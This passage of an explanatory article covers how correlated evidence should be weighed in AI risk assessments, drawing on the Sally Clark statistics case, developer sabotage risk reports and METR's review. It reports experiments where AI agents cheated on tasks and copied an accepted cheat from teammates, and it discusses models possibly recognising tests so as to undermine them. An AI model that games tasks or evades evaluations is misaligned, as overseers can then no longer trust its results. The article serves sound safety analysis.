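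Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

These agents were copies of the same model, so a shared weakness could have led many of them to cheat without imitating one another. But in another experiment, Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record the agents saw of their teammates' work, and cheating by an older model, GPT-4.1, rose from 9 to 86 per cent. The model and the instructions stayed the same, so the example must have caused the increase.

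An investigator who found that all five agents in a team had cheated, and applied the product rule to the 9 per cent rate, would get a probability of about 1 in 170,000 and conclude that something must be badly wrong with the model. But if the first agent has a 9 per cent chance of cheating and each of the others has an 86 per cent chance after seeing an accepted cheat, the chain rule gives 0.09 × 0.86⁴, or about 1 in 20. The investigator can learn a lot from the four later cheats about how easily the model copies others, but very little about what it does alone.

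The remedy also depends on why cheating occurs in clusters. If agents copy each other, separating them should help, but it won't fix a flaw they all share. In the networks, warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent.

The amount of copying varied greatly between tasks and models. On a different programming problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A correction for dependence measured with one model on one task could therefore be badly wrong for another model or task.

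### How developers combine the evidence

Anthropic's published risk assessments combine several kinds of evidence but give the overall rating in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026 Anthropic gave nearly the same rating to the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later assessment, the company has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

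These ratings are in words and are not calculated by multiplying likelihood ratios, so they avoid the false precision of a figure like 1 in 73 million. But a rating in words makes it hard for an outsider to see whether the same evidence has been counted twice.

The argument's structure does address dependence. Anthropic based its February 2026 case about sabotage on three claims. The first concerned what to expect based on earlier models and training, the second was that tests had found no dangerous and coherent goals, and the third was that the model could not have undermined those tests. The third claim determines how much weight the second deserves, as the 15 per cent did in the example of two clean results. It may also affect the first. If developers trusted earlier models because they passed similar tests, and those models could recognise the tests, the first two claims have the same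 weakness.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the rating. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments, but was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful partly because it comes from real use, so it can't be explained by the model recognising that it was being tested. It is still limited evidence about a system that might misbehave only when a rare opportunity arises.

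### Where the comparison with Clark breaks down

Full brothers share about half their genes, on average. Copies of an AI model are identical, so their outputs differ only because of differences in their input and randomness in how their text is generated. If you run a test on 1,000 copies, you can measure precisely how often the model fails it. But you still don't know whether the test detects danger, because a flaw in it would affect all 1,000 runs.

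Models that a company trains separately from the same starting point can share weaknesses, as brothers can. Hossain and colleagues trained two AI judges that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added the equivalent of only about a tenth of an independent vote.

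The prior odds are even harder to estimate than in Clark's case. The people who argued about her case had official counts, and they still disagreed about which explanation the prior odds favoured. Nobody has a comparable count of dangerous AI systems, and experts do not agree on which systems would qualify as dangerous. The table shows how the probability of danger in the first example changes with the prior.

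| Prior probability of danger | After one alarm | After two alarms, allowing for the quirk | After two alarms, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 13% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 63% | 92% |

Changing the prior by a factor of ten matters more here than correcting for the quirk. The 80 and 8 per cent figures would be uncertain too, since estimating them also requires systems that researchers already know to be dangerous or harmless.

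It would still be wrong to ignore a correlated alarm, since in the middle row of the table the second alarm raises the probability from 9 to 13 per cent. A test with different weaknesses would raise it more. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same idea to methods for making AI systems safe. It tentatively concludes from a theoretical analysis that many of these methods would fail under the same conditions, and it recommends giving special importance to research on those that would not.

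A criminal court presumes that the defendant is innocent, and a 13 per cent probability of guilt is far too low to convict. A company deciding whether to release an AI system need not use the same standard. If releasing a dangerous system would be 20 times as harmful as holding back a safe one, the company would minimise expected harm by holding back any system with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, or about 5 per cent. It should therefore hold back a system with a 13 per cent chance of being dangerous, just as it would if it had wrongly calculated the chance as 50 per cent.

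When the stakes are higher, wrongly treating clean results as independent could change the decision. If releasing a dangerous system would be 1,000 times as harmful as holding back a safe one, release is justified only if the probability that the system is dangerous is below about 1 in 1,000. After two clean results, the correct probability is 1 in 550, which is too high for release, but assuming independence gives 1 in 2,100, which would justify it.
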